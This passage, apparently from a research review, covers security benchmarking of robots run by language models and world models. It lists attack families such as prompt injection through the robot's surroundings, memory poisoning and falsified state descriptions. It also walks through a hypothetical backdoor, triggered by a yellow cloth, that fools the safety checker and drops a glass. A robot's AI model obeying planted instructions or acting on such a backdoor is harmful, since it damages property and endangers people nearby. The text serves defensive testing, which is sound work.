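The gap between the two rates is not a dependable safety margin either. Some corrupted plans failed because they called for impossible actions or for objects out of reach. A more capable robot might carry out more of these plans, so execution-level success could rise even if the attack stayed the same.

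ESTI-Bench calculates both rates only on tasks that the robot completes when it isn't attacked. This prevents ordinary failures from counting as successful attacks, but it can leave few tasks to measure. In one of the three test environments, the DeepSeek planner completed only 25% of the tasks without an attack, so its attack results there cover only those tasks.

Both rates also miss harm that the attacker did not intend, such as a kettle that falls during a failed attempt to break a glass. Checking only whether the robot finished the user's task would miss attacks in which it also completed the attacker's task, as it did in 12.5% of the runs in *When Prompts Control Robots*.

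### A four-step protocol

In their survey of world-model security, Liu and colleagues propose four steps for testing any attack or defence.

Testers should state the lifecycle stage where an attack enters and the property it damages, so that readers can tell which results are comparable. For example, a spoofed LiDAR signal and a sign that gives the robot orders both enter at state grounding, but the signal damages the robot's estimate of the world, while the sign damages its obedience to task and safety rules.

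For every attacked trial, testers log the predicted rollout, the safety checker's decision and the path the robot took together, which also lets them calculate the checker's error rate. The record of the outcome should come from an independent source. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat analysis of robots run by language models, describes an attacker who alters the robot's status messages before they reach its planner. The planner's log could then show a finished task while the robot was stuck in a doorway.

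Liu and colleagues warn that fixed sets of perturbations underestimate risk, because an attack may work only with certain object positions, lighting or levels of model uncertainty. They recommend using adaptive attacks and searching over these conditions instead of averaging across them. Averages can hide severe failures. In *BadWAM*, one model succeeded in 43.1% of attacked trials overall, but its success rate was 25% or lower on 17 of the 40 tasks. The average is still worth reporting, because the worst case alone does not show how common the problem is.

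Testing continues after the attack stops so that testers can measure the system's recovery and any lasting effects. Baek and colleagues add that testers should report what the system retains between sessions, because an attack's immediate success is not evidence that it caused lasting damage.

Liu and colleagues say the protocol needs no infrastructure beyond existing datasets and benchmarks, only changes in what testers log and report. This seems optimistic, since their survey found no reusable benchmark for two of the seven stages, and many VLAs have no rollout to log.

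### Which attacks to include, and where to test them

The four steps describe how to test an attack but not which attacks a benchmark should contain. The Wuhan survey by Liu and colleagues gives a minimum list. The same set of tasks should include harmless runs and seven families of attack:

- direct malicious instructions;
- instructions placed in the robot's surroundings or other indirect inputs;
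- disturbed sensor readings;
- a falsified description of the world's state;
- poisoned memory or context;
- manipulated actions or control interfaces;
- attacks that spread between robots.

Testers should use the same tasks for each family, all of which the robot can complete without an attack. They should keep logs of the model, the plan, the actions and the physical result.

The list leaves out poisoned training data and tampered model files, although 16 of the survey's 58 attack records involve the supply chain. A benchmark that followed the list exactly could miss a backdoor planted before the robot arrived. The list also has no separate entry for middleware or world-model predictions.

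The survey also proposes three levels of testing. Level 1 uses standard simulators, where researchers can repeat many trials under controlled conditions. Level 2 tests whether a digital attack still works through real sensors, for instance by printing a pattern and photographing it with the robot's camera. Level 3 uses a real robot in a closed loop. For dangerous trials, the survey calls for safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop.

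Gong and colleagues suggest a different sequence of stages, from text responses to plans, simulation and real-world execution. It starts earlier, so it can show whether a robot that refuses in words still produces a harmful plan, but it has no separate stage for real sensors. The two sequences could be combined.

A test on a real robot may cover only part of an attack. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* reports a physical trial in which a humanoid robot was supposed to walk a set route and return, but instead turned towards a computer. The planner received no camera images, so the researchers wrote its description of the scene by hand. The trial shows that a false description can redirect a real robot, but not that an attacker could produce that description by deceiving the robot's sensors.

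Some attacks may be too risky for the third level. BadWAM did not use physical robots because its attack searches for harmful movements whose consequences could not be limited in advance. According to the paper, such a test would need a separate safety layer, conservative limits on motion and force, and supervision suited to the hardware.

### Following one backdoor

Liu and colleagues divide the lifecycle of a world-model backdoor into five phases: implantation, dormancy, activation, expression and reinforcement. The table applies these phases to a hypothetical attack on a kitchen robot and splits expression into a false prediction and a wrong action.

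| Step | What happens | Log needed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned demonstration | A contributor adds recordings in which a yellow cloth is in view and the robot lets go of a glass too early. The labels call these successes. | The source of every recording and a list of the models trained on it |
| Dormancy | The model passes its ordinary tests and survives fine-tuning. | Model versions, training settings and test results |
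| Trigger | Someone leaves a yellow cloth on the counter. | Camera images, the robot's estimate of the scene and the true scene |
| False prediction | The world model predicts that the glass will land on the shelf, and the checker approves. | Every candidate rollout, its score, the predicted risk and the checker's decision |
| Wrong action | The arm lets go early and the glass breaks. | Commands sent, movements measured and an independent record of the result |
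| Stored experience | The robot records a success and reuses the record. | The source of each memory, its copies, and later plans or training runs that used it |

The evidence for the whole chain is incomplete. Liu and colleagues support it with studies of BadVLA, DropVLA, State Backdoor and SilentDrift. All four attacks target policies that output actions without exposing a rollout, so the studies cannot show the false prediction in the middle of the chain.

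Logs show the order of events but do not prove that one caused the next. A tester could rerun the task in a simulator and replace the false prediction with the correct one. If the arm still dropped the glass, the backdoor must also affect the robot's actions by another route, and a defence that repaired only the predictions would fail. The tester could also remove the cloth in another run to check whether it was the trigger.

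The logs also help show whether the system was repaired or only its symptom was blocked. If a monitor stopped the arm in time, the glass would not break, but the next yellow cloth would trigger the same false prediction.

In a real home, such detailed logs would create a privacy risk because they would include images of residents and records of their habits. Gong and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that could prove a record is genuine or reveal only part of it. They note that each method is a partial solution.

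### One benchmark or linked tests

The Wuhan team argues that researchers can meaningfully compare the risks of different attack surfaces only if they test every attack on the same tasks and keep logs at every layer. Gong and colleagues also want a unified protocol and warn that parts that are trustworthy on their own can create new risks when combined. A single benchmark for all seven stages would meet both demands but would have several drawbacks.

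Measuring an attack across stages can take a lot of time and computation. The surveys give no estimate, but by a rough calculation, testing seven attack families on three robots with four defence settings, 100 tasks and five repeats would require 42,000 runs. At three minutes each, physical trials would take 2,100 hours, or about 88 continuous days. BadWAM has a much narrower scope, yet its main results required 14,400 simulated trials, with 17 model calls for each attacked planning step. Raising the search budget from 1 to 32 queries per step made the attack on one model about 11 times slower and lowered that model's success rate from 67.8% to 60.3%.

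Smaller projects already postpone such work. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which presents a defence for robots controlled by language models, reports a limited test on several models. It postpones full-scale reproduction of RoboPAIR, BadRobot and RoboGuard, as well as tests in a simulator or ROS 2 system.

Attacks are also hard to measure on models with no visible plan. Liu and colleagues list auditing such models as an open problem, and the Wuhan team wants future VLAs to expose signals such as uncertainty and safety cost. Until they do, a benchmark cannot measure planning-level success for many VLAs. It should mark that score as unavailable, because a zero would wrongly suggest that the attack had failed at the planning stage. It could still use execution-level success to compare these VLAs with other robots.

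A fixed benchmark can also reward narrow defences. If every backdoor test used a yellow cloth, a developer could score well by making the robot ignore yellow cloths. Baek and colleagues similarly distinguish protection against one tested attack from evidence for a broader security claim. Only seven of the 22 studies they examined in detail tested a defence. Regularly replaced private test cases and attackers who adapt to each defence would make narrow tuning harder.

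Liu and colleagues recommend repeating security tests whenever the robot's body, the environment or the size of the model changes. The body matters because a 5 cm position error may make a gripper miss a mug but hardly affect a car in the middle of its lane. An average of their failure rates would describe neither robot, so a shared benchmark would have to report results for each body separately.

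Linking the tests for each stage would avoid some of these drawbacks. Separate teams could maintain the tests but use the same tasks, starting scenes, attack budgets and log format. The state grounding test would save the false scene estimates it produced, and the prediction test would start its rollouts from them. The checker would then be tested on those rollouts. In the earlier example, this would have shown that the checker missed 80% of the dangerous actions, not 10%. Researchers could also replace an outdated test without rebuilding the others.

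For another team to repeat a test, the shared logs would have to include the model version, permissions, starting memory and initial state of the environment, as well as inputs and scores. Baek and colleagues point out that the same model and prompt can lead to different behaviour if the memory or tool responses differ.

Linked tests have a serious weakness because recorded data cannot react to the robot's movements, so each set would need some complete closed-loop trials as a check. If the linked tests predicted harm in 20% of trials but harm occurred in 35% of the complete trials, the linked tests would be missing an important interaction.

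Linked tests with a small set of complete trials seem better than a single benchmark for now. They can include VLAs that show no plan, and each laboratory can contribute the stages and robots it has. A single benchmark would make more sense once researchers have working tests for the training and imagination stages, which would otherwise be its weakest parts.
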